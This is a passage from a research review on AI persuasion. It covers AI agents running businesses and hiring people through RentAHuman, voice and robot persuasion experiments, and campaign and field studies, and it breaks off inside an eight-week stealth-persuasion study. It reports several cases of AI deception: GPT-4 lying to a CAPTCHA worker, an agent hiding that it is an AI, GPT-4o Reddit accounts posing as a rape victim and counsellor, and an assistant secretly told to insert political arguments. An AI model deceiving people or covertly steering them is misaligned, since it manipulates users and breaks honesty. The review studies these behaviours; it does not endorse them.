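That episode is hard to reconcile with the claim by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that these businesses run without a single human decision-maker. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Andon Labs benefits from the attention whether its agents succeed or fail amusingly, and it chooses which anecdotes to publish. The reported lack of profit is less likely to be marketing.

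The company's café in Stockholm did worse. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona started in mid-April with $21,000. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. In under a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

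Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account, in which the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Their job was to follow Mona's instructions, but they refused this one. When an AI acts through people, they can judge each instruction before carrying it out, whereas a robot taking orders from Mona might well have put the eggs in the oven.

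### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs to people. According to its founder's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If both figures are right, it was earning four cents a month per user.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about it, based on the 303 jobs on public view on 20 February. Of these, 99 had arrived through channels built for software and the rest through the ordinary web page. People can use the software channels too, so this doesn't show that AI agents posted all 99. Some accounts do look automated, including one that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. The site labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including jobs that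 came through the software channels, so workers could not tell who or what was hiring them.

Only 14 of the jobs required someone to be in a particular place. One poster wanted an item delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account wrote, "I need a body," and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with dimensions and holes for cameras, a job that 31 people applied for.

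Much of this work may never have been done. The jobs had places for 12,049 workers. One table in Mehta and Deshkumar's paper puts the share filled at 0.8%, but elsewhere the paper counts 295 filled places, which is 2.4%. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). One of the two researchers also tried a small job, following an Instagram page and sending proof with the application. The poster never accepted the application or paid, but gained a follower. Getting people to work in the hope of payment is an old trick, and software can use it on hundreds of applicants at once.

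Some of the jobs were plainly for fraud. Eight involved opening accounts for someone else, and one of these offered $150 for each verified financial account. Four involved posing as someone else professionally. The most explicit of these offered $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to an English speaker who would attend job interviews and daily team meetings under another person's profile. The median pay across all jobs on the site was $25 per worker.

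Mehta and Deshkumar take the impersonation jobs as evidence that malicious people used the site, since these jobs were posted through the web page. They found no case of an attacker hijacking somebody else's agent to post jobs, though they think the site's design allows it. They also tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 jobs. The rules flagged 52 jobs, and the researchers had judged 51 of those abusive. Simple screening could therefore have caught a lot of the abuse, at least until fraudsters learned to word their advertisements more carefully.

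### Payment did most of the work

| Case | Did the AI choose to deceive? | Did the deception work? | Why people acted | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | Yes, when asked if it was a robot | The worker continued, but might have anyway | Mainly pay | None |
| Claudius's shop | Probably not; its false claims look like errors | Does not apply | Prior agreement and a fee | Stocked shelves |
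| Bengt's gym | It did not disclose that it was an AI | The worker finished the job; the effect of the omission is unknown | Pay | An assembled gym |
| Luna's hiring | It disclosed only when cornered | Perhaps, with applicants who never asked | Wages | A staffed shop |
| Mona's café | No reported case | Does not apply | Wages | A working café |
| RentAHuman jobs | Unclear, since people may have written them | Mostly unknown | Pay, or the hope of it | Few on-site jobs, mostly of unknown outcome |

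Pay or a prior agreement is enough to explain what people did in every row, so these cases are little evidence of how persuasive AI is. They suggest that an agent with money can get ordinary physical work done without being persuasive. For jobs like that, a robot would be convenient but would not give the agent much more power.

Deception is useful when people would refuse if they knew the truth. The table has no case in which an AI acting alone tricked someone into a harmful physical act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that such crimes are possible, because an agent that hires a human "gains all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to". But like a human criminal, the agent gains only the capabilities that someone agrees to use for it.

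### Is it just ordinary fraud?

Fraudsters hired helpers long before AI agents existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research finding that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human clients, involved abuse such as bulk account creation. They also cite prices as low as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. GPT-4's task cost roughly $30 and ended with one solved CAPTCHA, one expired CAPTCHA and an account it couldn't get into, a worse result than any competent fraudster would have got.

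Cost may be where AI makes a difference. Suppose each approach to a possible helper costs *c*, a fraction *p* of people agree, and each helper then receives a payment *w*. On average, one helper costs:

*c* / *p* + *w*

Say a human recruiter spends ten minutes on each approach at $20 an hour, so *c* is $3.33, and an AI spends five cents. Both pay helpers $25. (Apart from the $25, which matches the median on RentAHuman, the numbers are invented.)

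| Request | Share who agree | Cost per helper, human recruiter | Cost per helper, AI recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary errand | 1 in 2 | $31.67 | $25.10 |
| Something most people find suspicious | 1 in 1,000 | $3,358 | $75 |

Using the AI cuts the cost of the ordinary errand by about a fifth, because nearly all the money goes to the worker, and the cost of the suspicious request by about 98%. Cheap conversation therefore matters most for requests that nearly everybody refuses, which include most fraud and the search for one willing helper that Bostrom described.

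Better persuasion would also lower the recruiting cost by raising *p*, the share of people who agree. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports on AI Security Institute research with nearly 100,000 participants in which AI systems beat humans at deception. But doubling *p* only halves the recruiting cost, while the cheaper conversation in this example divides it by 67. A fraudster might therefore gain more from a cheap AI that is as convincing as a person than from a much more convincing one that costs as much as a person to run.

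The calculation leaves out several obstacles. Approaching a thousand people is as hard to keep secret here as in Bostrom's scenario, and a website can block the account after the first few. Mona's running costs show that a busy agent isn't always cheap. Petersson says that Vendo was good at a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for many things in parallel. Mass recruitment involves the same kind of parallel work, although an operator could divide it among separate copies. But Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, so a trick or filter that works on one copy may work on all of them.

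Even an AI that can recruit people cheaply depends on the people it recruits. A recruit can ask an awkward question partway through, do the job badly, take the money and disappear, or go to the police. A robot that followed every order would do none of these things, so a malicious AI or owner would find it most useful for jobs that people refuse.

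## What changes when AI speaks aloud or has a body, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have also tested AI persuasion outside typed chat, by having AI phone people, speak to them through a computer or talk with them through a robot. Apart from one large set of phone calls, these experiments were small. Most compared one voice or body with another, so they can't show whether AI is more persuasive with a voice or body than through text.

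### Phone calls about politics

Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and had an AI telephone them. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. Participants first answered the same three questions about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor: whether it does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it makes democracy stronger. The researchers combined the answers into one score per subject. They then randomly assigned each person a subject to discuss and a male- or female-sounding caller, balancing the groups by participants' gender and party.

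*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes how the calls worked. Software turned the person's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices spoke it. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Calls lasted two to three minutes. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, though it did not say so during the call.

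On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's side, though Век gives no figure for how far. Opinions on defence moved more than opinions on aid to the poor, and women changed their minds more than men. Whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall. The researchers wanted this result most, because earlier studies had found women less persuasive in politics but could not separate the sound of a woman's voice from the way she argued. Researchers can give an AI the same instructions for both voices, whereas even trained actors struggle to keep their speech habits constant.

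*The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, also reports "important penalties" for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. These penalties were reportedly small and came from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing.

Because every caller had a voice, we can't learn from comparing the voices whether GPT-4o persuades people better by talking than by typing. But the calls suggest that spoken persuasion needs few words. At 150 words a minute, the two speakers in a three-minute call would say about 450 words in total. If the AI did two-thirds of the talking, it said about 300 words, roughly the length of one typed reply from the AI in the debater experiments.

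*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 spent four turns arguing against each participant's view of a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid". Thirty-two participants typed to the AI and 24 talked with it aloud. Both groups moved further towards the AI's side than a control group that discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p < 0.001 for text and p = 0.002 for speech).

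This is good evidence that GPT-5 can persuade people in a spoken conversation, but weak evidence about what speech adds. The people who talked could also read the arguments in a transcript. A comparison between 24 and 32 people has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 13 points, as large as the AI's whole effect in the debater experiments. The control group appears to have had only nine people, because the four groups totaled 171 and, besides those 24 and 32, another 106 discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job.

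### Choosing a voice, or stealing one

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia) reports a field experiment with chatbots that spoke to customers, in which no single voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than flirtatious ones, and plain statements did better than questions. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekend. With this many combinations, some differences will appear by chance, so a company looking for the most persuasive voice would need to test a promising combination again before relying on it.

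University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research linking greater persuasion to voices that resemble the listener's own. If that holds up, a company with recordings of its customers could make an assistant sound a little like each of them. This could make the assistant more persuasive without improving its arguments, and few customers would notice.

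Fraudsters use voices more crudely, to impersonate people. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes how a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a short recording of what sounded like the daughter in a panic, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400, though her daughter was at work. The recording worked because it sounded like her daughter, whom a text message could not have impersonated as convincingly. Even if a voice doesn't make an argument stronger, here it plainly adds to the risk of deception, and it does so without a body.

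### How speech changes the AI's speed advantage

In the debater experiments, the AI lost its lead over the coached champions when researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. People talk much faster than they type, so a spoken conversation should help them. How much it would help is an inference from the typing data, since Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. Suppose that everyone speaks at 150 words a minute:

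speaking time in seconds = words ÷ 150 × 60

| Persuader | Average words in a typed reply | Time taken to reply in text | Time needed to say the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | 118 seconds |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 24 seconds |

Speech removes much of the speed advantage that AI has in text. The human debaters wrote about 34 words a minute but could speak more than four times as fast. The AI would need two minutes to say what it had delivered at once in text, and a listener would probably interrupt before it finished.

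Speaking aloud might not remove all of the AI's lead in checkable claims. The debaters spent some of their 95 seconds reading and thinking, and they would still have to think when speaking. The AI also made more claims per word when it had to be brief. At human pace it made about 12 checkable claims in some 350 words, or one for every 29 words. The coached debaters made between four and five in about 280 words, or one for every 60. If each side kept the same ratio of claims to words and spoke for seven minutes, the AI would make about 36 claims and the debater about 17.

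However, the AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters when it wrote at human pace, yet it only tied with them. Spoken claims are also harder to take in, because listeners can't reread them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. If so, slowing the AI to the speed of speech could make it less persuasive too. A reasonable guess is that a good human speaker would do much better against AI in a spoken debate than in a typed one, and might match the AI.

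An AI caller slightly worse than a professional could still have more influence in total, because it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

### A face on a screen

Hackenburg and colleagues warn against applying their results to spoken or face-to-face conversation, which differs from text in more than speed. They say people might be either more or less persuasive in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, where rapport, the speaker's standing and "embodied empathy" may matter more.

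They also cite two studies that give some reason to expect that showing a face adds little to persuasion. In 2021, Wittenberg and colleagues found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In 2025, Santoro and colleagues found that careful, nonjudgmental listening, one of the skills people often credit for the power of a personal conversation, did not make people more persuasive in video conversations. Only the first study compared video with text.

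Both studies used human persuaders, but they suggest that an AI avatar, a computer-generated talking face on a screen, may be only slightly more persuasive than a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about robots, because a physical body could add more than video does. In Li's review of older experiments, robots were more persuasive in the same room as people than on video.

### Text standing in for a robot

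Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) studied persuasive robots without using a robot. In *Never say never*, they asked ChatGPT to play a robot that takes an elderly patient to physiotherapy, and they wrote the patient's lines in advance. The patient is not in the mood, refuses again, then complains of a painful knee and finally of flu. ChatGPT wrote the robot's replies and chose a facial expression and speaking speed for each one.

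The researchers ran 14 versions, which differed in what they told ChatGPT about itself, the patient and the situation. Twenty-seven people who read some of the dialogues rated the robot as more persuasive when its instructions gave it an assertive or expressive personality, or included the patient's age and former job. Extra information about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because ChatGPT already had that information.

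These ratings show how persuasive the dialogue looked to onlookers. Because the patient was fictional, they can't show whether it would get a real patient to attend physiotherapy. Onlookers may also overrate personal details, since tailoring added less than half a point on average in Hackenburg's experiments with real listeners. In the simplest version of the dialogue, ChatGPT stopped pressing the patient to attend once the patient mentioned flu, and suggested rescheduling the session.

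Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a tactic that could be used in a home with several talking machines. In a typed chat, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them to improve their diets. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined in as a fellow listener. Yuu began by expressing scepticism, which it dropped at the third of five turns in some chats and maintained throughout in others. Some people also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand about sleep, exercise or cleaning.

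Attitudes changed most when people had chatted with Yuu first and then saw it give in. People also became more accepting at the moment Yuu did. Attitudes changed less when Yuu held out. Some of the difference between the two versions arises because a stubborn companion weakens the persuader's case, so adding a companion that gives in to an ordinary one-to-one conversation may have a much smaller effect than that difference suggests.

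Yuu's change of mind was staged, much like the happy car owners in Rosenberg's coffeehouse. The researchers had decided in advance when it would happen, so it gave participants no evidence about the quality of the arguments. Sasaki and Inaba also describe an earlier experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, in which some people watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent. Their liking for a topic changed more than it did among people the robot tried to persuade directly. However, Fujiwara and colleagues found that using several machines to argue for the same position made people feel alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

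### Two real robots

In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 Turbo to Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A generative social robot is one whose speech comes from a generative AI model, and here the model also produced Pepper's gestures. Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, 20 school lessons among subjects, and 400 grams of food among ingredients. In each case, Pepper then argued for the option they had given the least, and they could question it before deciding again.

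People followed Pepper's suggestion in 22 of 36 cases (61%), most often for the meal (9 of 12) and least often for the charities (6 of 12). Their general attitudes to the three subjects did not change. One participant called the robot unpersuasive because it was "too robot-like", yet took its advice all three times. People's own accounts may therefore be a poor guide to how much a robot can influence what they do.

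The 61% is less striking than it sounds because Pepper asked for very little. With the charities, for example, it typically suggested moving 10 francs, and no real charity gained or lost anything. Nobody received the same suggestions from a screen or a sheet of paper, so it is unclear how many people would have gone along without the robot. Pepper was also handicapped by taking about three seconds to answer and not letting people interrupt. The researchers have since built a version that answers in under a second and lets people cut in.

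The other robot, which could not talk, was a wheeled service table built for *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025). A researcher drove it with a PlayStation controller. The researchers told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them to wait for their course credits. The table then rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question survey. The table was 95 centimetres high for half of the students and 132 centimetres high for the other half.

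Nearly three-quarters of the students picked up the tablet, 17 of 22 with the short table and 15 of 22 with the tall one. Students who met the short table then answered significantly more questions. This surprised the researchers, since people tend to comply more with taller people. In earlier studies, people gave less authority to someone speaking through a short telepresence robot (a screen on wheels for remote meetings), but in other experiments they found short robots safer and more comfortable to be near.

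This result counts against the idea that people comply more with an imposing machine, as did older experiments in which robots in positions of authority had only weak influence. People may cooperate more with a small, harmless-looking one. But all the students were sitting down in a robotics laboratory, and they had been warned that they might meet robots. The experiment also did not include a condition in which the tablet simply lay on a table.

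| Experiment | How the machine communicated | People | Real robot? | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busby's phone calls | Synthetic voice | About 4,300 | No | Caller's voice and subject |
| Moore and colleagues | Text, or voice with a transcript | 171 | No | Subject, and text or voice |
| *Never say never* | Written dialogues for people to rate | 27 | No | What ChatGPT knew |
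| Sasaki and Inaba | Text | 480 | No | Whether a second AI took part and gave in |
| *Exploring persuasive Interactions* | Voice and gestures | 12 | Yes, running on GPT-4 Turbo | Robot's clothes and what it knew about them |
| Faber and colleagues | Movement and a written request | 44 | Yes, with a human driver | Robot's height |

None of these experiments had the same AI try to persuade some people through a robot and others without one. Vonschallen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that came closer. It compared voice and text agents with a robot that ran on a language model, and the robot kept people more engaged. Engagement could lead to more persuasion if people talk to the machine for longer, but it may only mean that they enjoyed themselves.

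### What a body might give back

If AI loses some of its speed advantage when it speaks, a robot would need other advantages to be more persuasive than a chatbot. The most plausible are its presence in the room, what it can observe, repeated contact and people's attachment to it. The older experiments support an effect of presence. The new ones add little evidence about this, because everyone who met Pepper met it in person.

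A robot at home could observe far more than a chatbot, but none of these experiments tested whether this would make it more persuasive. Pepper did not interpret what its cameras saw. All 12 participants thought it would have persuaded them better if it had known more about them, and the onlookers in the physiotherapy study would probably have agreed. In text conversations, however, tailoring had only a very small benefit, although those experiments used short profiles and a robot that had watched a family for a year would know much more.

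Trust in a robot may grow with repeated contact. After each decision, Pepper's users rated how far they agreed that they now trusted the robot more. On a seven-point scale, average agreement rose from 4.2 after the first decision to 5.3 after the third. Liking rose in the same way. But everyone made the decisions in the same order, ending with the meal, where they found the advice most useful, so the topic of the decision may explain the increase. The whole session also took only about an hour.

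An hour is also too short to measure attachment. Someone who has lived with a robot for two years might defer to it, or might have stopped listening to it.

### How a humanlike appearance can deceive

A robot's looks can give people a false belief before it says anything. For two-thirds of Pepper's users, the researchers dressed the robot in a dark jacket and glasses to suggest competence. The same language model was behind it whatever it wore. The glasses also suggested that Pepper could see, when it could not make sense of anything in front of it. (The groups had only four people each, so the experiment can't show whether the clothes worked.)

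Movement can mislead in the same way. One participant liked how Pepper moved its head while speaking, because it made the robot seem more human. People may also have thought Pepper understood them better than it did. It misheard at least one word in 92 of the 234 things they said, but they usually didn't notice because the reply still fitted.

Displays of emotion are more troubling because they can change what people do. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it appeared nervous and afraid. In another, by Wills and colleagues, people were more willing to donate when a robot used humanlike gaze and facial expressions. In the physiotherapy dialogues, ChatGPT picked expressions such as "happiness" from a list as it wrote its arguments. A machine can choose the expression that suits its request whether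 or not it has anything like a feeling.

The robot's frightened face meets the definition of deception if people believe that the robot is frightened and its makers gave it that face so that people would obey. Many people will know that the fear is a performance, as they do with a cartoon character. If the face still affects them, the robot is manipulating them through their emotions without deceiving them. Few would object if the building really is on fire. It would be harder to defend a robot that used the same trembling voice to get its owner to buy a better burglar alarm.

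Telling people that they are dealing with a machine keeps them from mistaking an AI for a person, but it doesn't correct the belief that the machine can see, has understood or cares about the answer. Busby's participants knew that their caller would be an AI, and their opinions still changed.

### How many people robots could reach

Few people yet live with a humanoid robot that could try to persuade them. GigaAI began household testing with 100 robots, while a single university study by Busby and his colleagues reached about 4,300 people by telephone.

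Such small numbers limit what robots could do to public opinion, however persuasive they were. As a rough measure:

total change in opinion = people reached × average change per person

Suppose that 100 robots each live with three people and move each person by 20 points, for a total of 6,000 points. A chatbot that moved a million users by a tenth of a point each would produce a total of 100,000. All of these figures are invented except the 100 robots. It would take about 1,700 robots to match the chatbot, a number that a manufacturer could conceivably build.

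The calculation matters less to anyone who already lives with a robot, because a thief who hacks one household's robot, or a company that pressures one frail customer, does not need a large audience.

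## Whether persuasion works outside experiments, and the sceptics' case, 2020 to 2026

Changing an election, or what a whole population believes, requires reaching millions of people and keeping their attention. Sceptics doubt that AI can do this, though most accept that it argues well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beats champion debaters in experiments with typed conversations, but the researchers paid everyone who took part to stay and talk.

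In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment ensures that people receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it. The psychologist Carl Hovland was already trying in 1959 to explain why persuasion looked stronger in experiments than in surveys of ordinary life.

### Small effects before chatbots

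In 2020 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements. The effects were small whatever the context, message, sender or audience. The advertisements shifted opinions of a candidate by roughly a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal effects on how people voted. Most voters already have a party and have heard the arguments by the time a campaign reaches them.

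The older research shows that ordinary political messages achieve little, even with heavy spending. It doesn't establish a limit on how persuasive AI can be, because an advertisement can't answer an objection, and conversations with AI did better in the election experiments.

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier applied similar reasoning to fears that generative AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, they argued that false content was already plentiful and that a small minority consumed most of it, so a larger supply would not by itself increase the audience. Better fakes would add little, because crude ones already satisfied the people who wanted to believe them. Personalised messages would require good data and would still have to reach the right person.

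Their point about personalisation has held up well, since tailoring helped very little in the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The point about supply and demand fits websites and social media posts better than assistants, because an assistant could give political content to someone who only asked about a mortgage.

Two other doubts appeared in an August 2026 feature in the journal *Science*. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that each new communication technology had set off similar alarm, much of which proved exaggerated. That is a reason for caution, but none of the earlier technologies could hold a conversation. The sociologist Robb Willer thinks that people have studied persuasion for so long that it may already be almost as effective as it can be. The debater experiments only partly fit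 his view, because the AI's effect on opinion was more than 1.5 times the champions'.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured both of Zaller's steps, starting with acceptance. In a survey experiment, a short chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Both models are older than the ones that beat the debaters, so newer AI might do better than the advertisements.

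They then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook, and worked out the cost of using Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. To estimate the cost of a vote, they divided the cost of a conversation by the 5 points that had lasted five weeks.

| How people came to the chatbot | What it produced | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per vote |
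|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta | 55 conversations for $199.74 of advertising | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta offering $1 | 102 conversations, 73 of them with at least two statements from the user | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | No test; a calculation from known fees | $2.39 | $48 |

Sceptics' favourite number is in the middle row. Of the 8,253 people shown the offer of a dollar, 73, fewer than one in a hundred, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Many of the others probably scrolled past without reading the offer, so they did not all refuse to discuss politics, but either way a campaign would not get a conversation with them.

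Chen and colleagues put the cost of winning a vote through ordinary advertising at $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites the comparison as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. It depends heavily on one assumption, however. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%:

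cost per vote = cost per view ÷ (lasting effect in the survey × share that survives in real life)

If an ad costs 5 cents a view and has a lasting effect of 5 points, and 1% of that effect survives, a vote costs 0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), or $100. At the experts' median survival rate of 14%, a vote costs about $7. The estimates for the chatbot assume that its whole survey effect survives, although people who came through Meta engaged with it less than people on Prolific did. On less generous assumptions, advertising would be several times cheaper than the chatbot.

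The chatbot is also harder to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign whose chatbot talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the one-dollar offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. These estimates may be too high, because people tend to trust a university's invitation more than a campaign's.

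In a September 2026 article, Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Some of the researchers who measured large effects agree about attention. David Rand, a researcher on the election experiments, points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, according to AIhub.

### The 2026 midterms and foreign influence campaigns

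Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the American midterm elections of November 2026. The elections should have been a good place to see an effect if AI had become a powerful persuader in daily life. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have caused a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

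This evidence counts against a huge effect but can't rule out a modest one. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point shift towards the Republicans. Also, if advertisements won people over in September, polls in October would already have counted the change, so it wouldn't appear as a polling error. Most importantly, the experiments that alarmed people tested conversation rather than AI-generated advertisements.

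Some campaigns did try conversation with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that are loaded with campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", was one of the candidates who used them. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

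NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports figures from Vector Political, a company that sells AI text conversations with voters. In almost all campaigns, a person writes the first message and the AI takes over once the voter answers. By July the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also says that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both rates could be right if the company texts the same people several times or doesn't count one-word replies as conversations.

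None of these numbers measures persuasion. A voter who texts a bot for an hour may be a supporter, a bored opponent or someone trying to make it say something embarrassing. A campaign would have to run a field experiment to learn how the bots affected opinion. But the reply rates resemble the one found on Meta, which makes it less likely that the result involving the 73 people was a fluke.

Tadepalli calls foreign influence campaigns ineffective, although their operators are willing to lie and should gain the most from text that is easy to produce. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and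 one that changed a few minds while drawing little notice would be the hardest to catch.

One case is awkward for the sceptics. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the AI accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of real users did. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry.

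The Reddit users were unpaid and didn't know they were talking to a machine, so the forum was much closer to ordinary life than a survey. But people go to that forum to hear objections, so the AI didn't have to overcome the usual reluctance to engage. The case suggests that AI can persuade strangers in real-world settings, by lying if necessary, once they have asked for an argument.

Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, reviews both kinds of evidence and places present AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments, and says he is moderately uncertain. This is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, but the lack of visible effects would be lasting reassurance only if it meant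 that AI persuades badly. It could also mean that few people listen to AI or that few have yet tried hard to use it to persuade.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The owner of an AI assistant that people already use could reach them without advertising, by changing the assistant's instructions so that it slips arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment during the summer of 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

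The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 had the ordinary assistant. The other 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey.

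Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have fixed opinions about it, and it fits naturally into talk about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since Sam Altman of OpenAI chairs a non-profit that has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to make its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

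| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for or against $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden persuasion probably had a real effect, but the evidence is borderline. The result passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test for movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but the 95% interval touches zero. The 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance. In seven weekly surveys during the study, the researchers detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

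The timing favours the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, whereas some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the last survey. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the effect of the hidden remarks was so small. Without that survey, the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

#### Why so little happened

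The assistant mentioned basic income in just 3.4% or so of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so for all three groups the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and introduced buttons that suggested financial topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered at least one mention.

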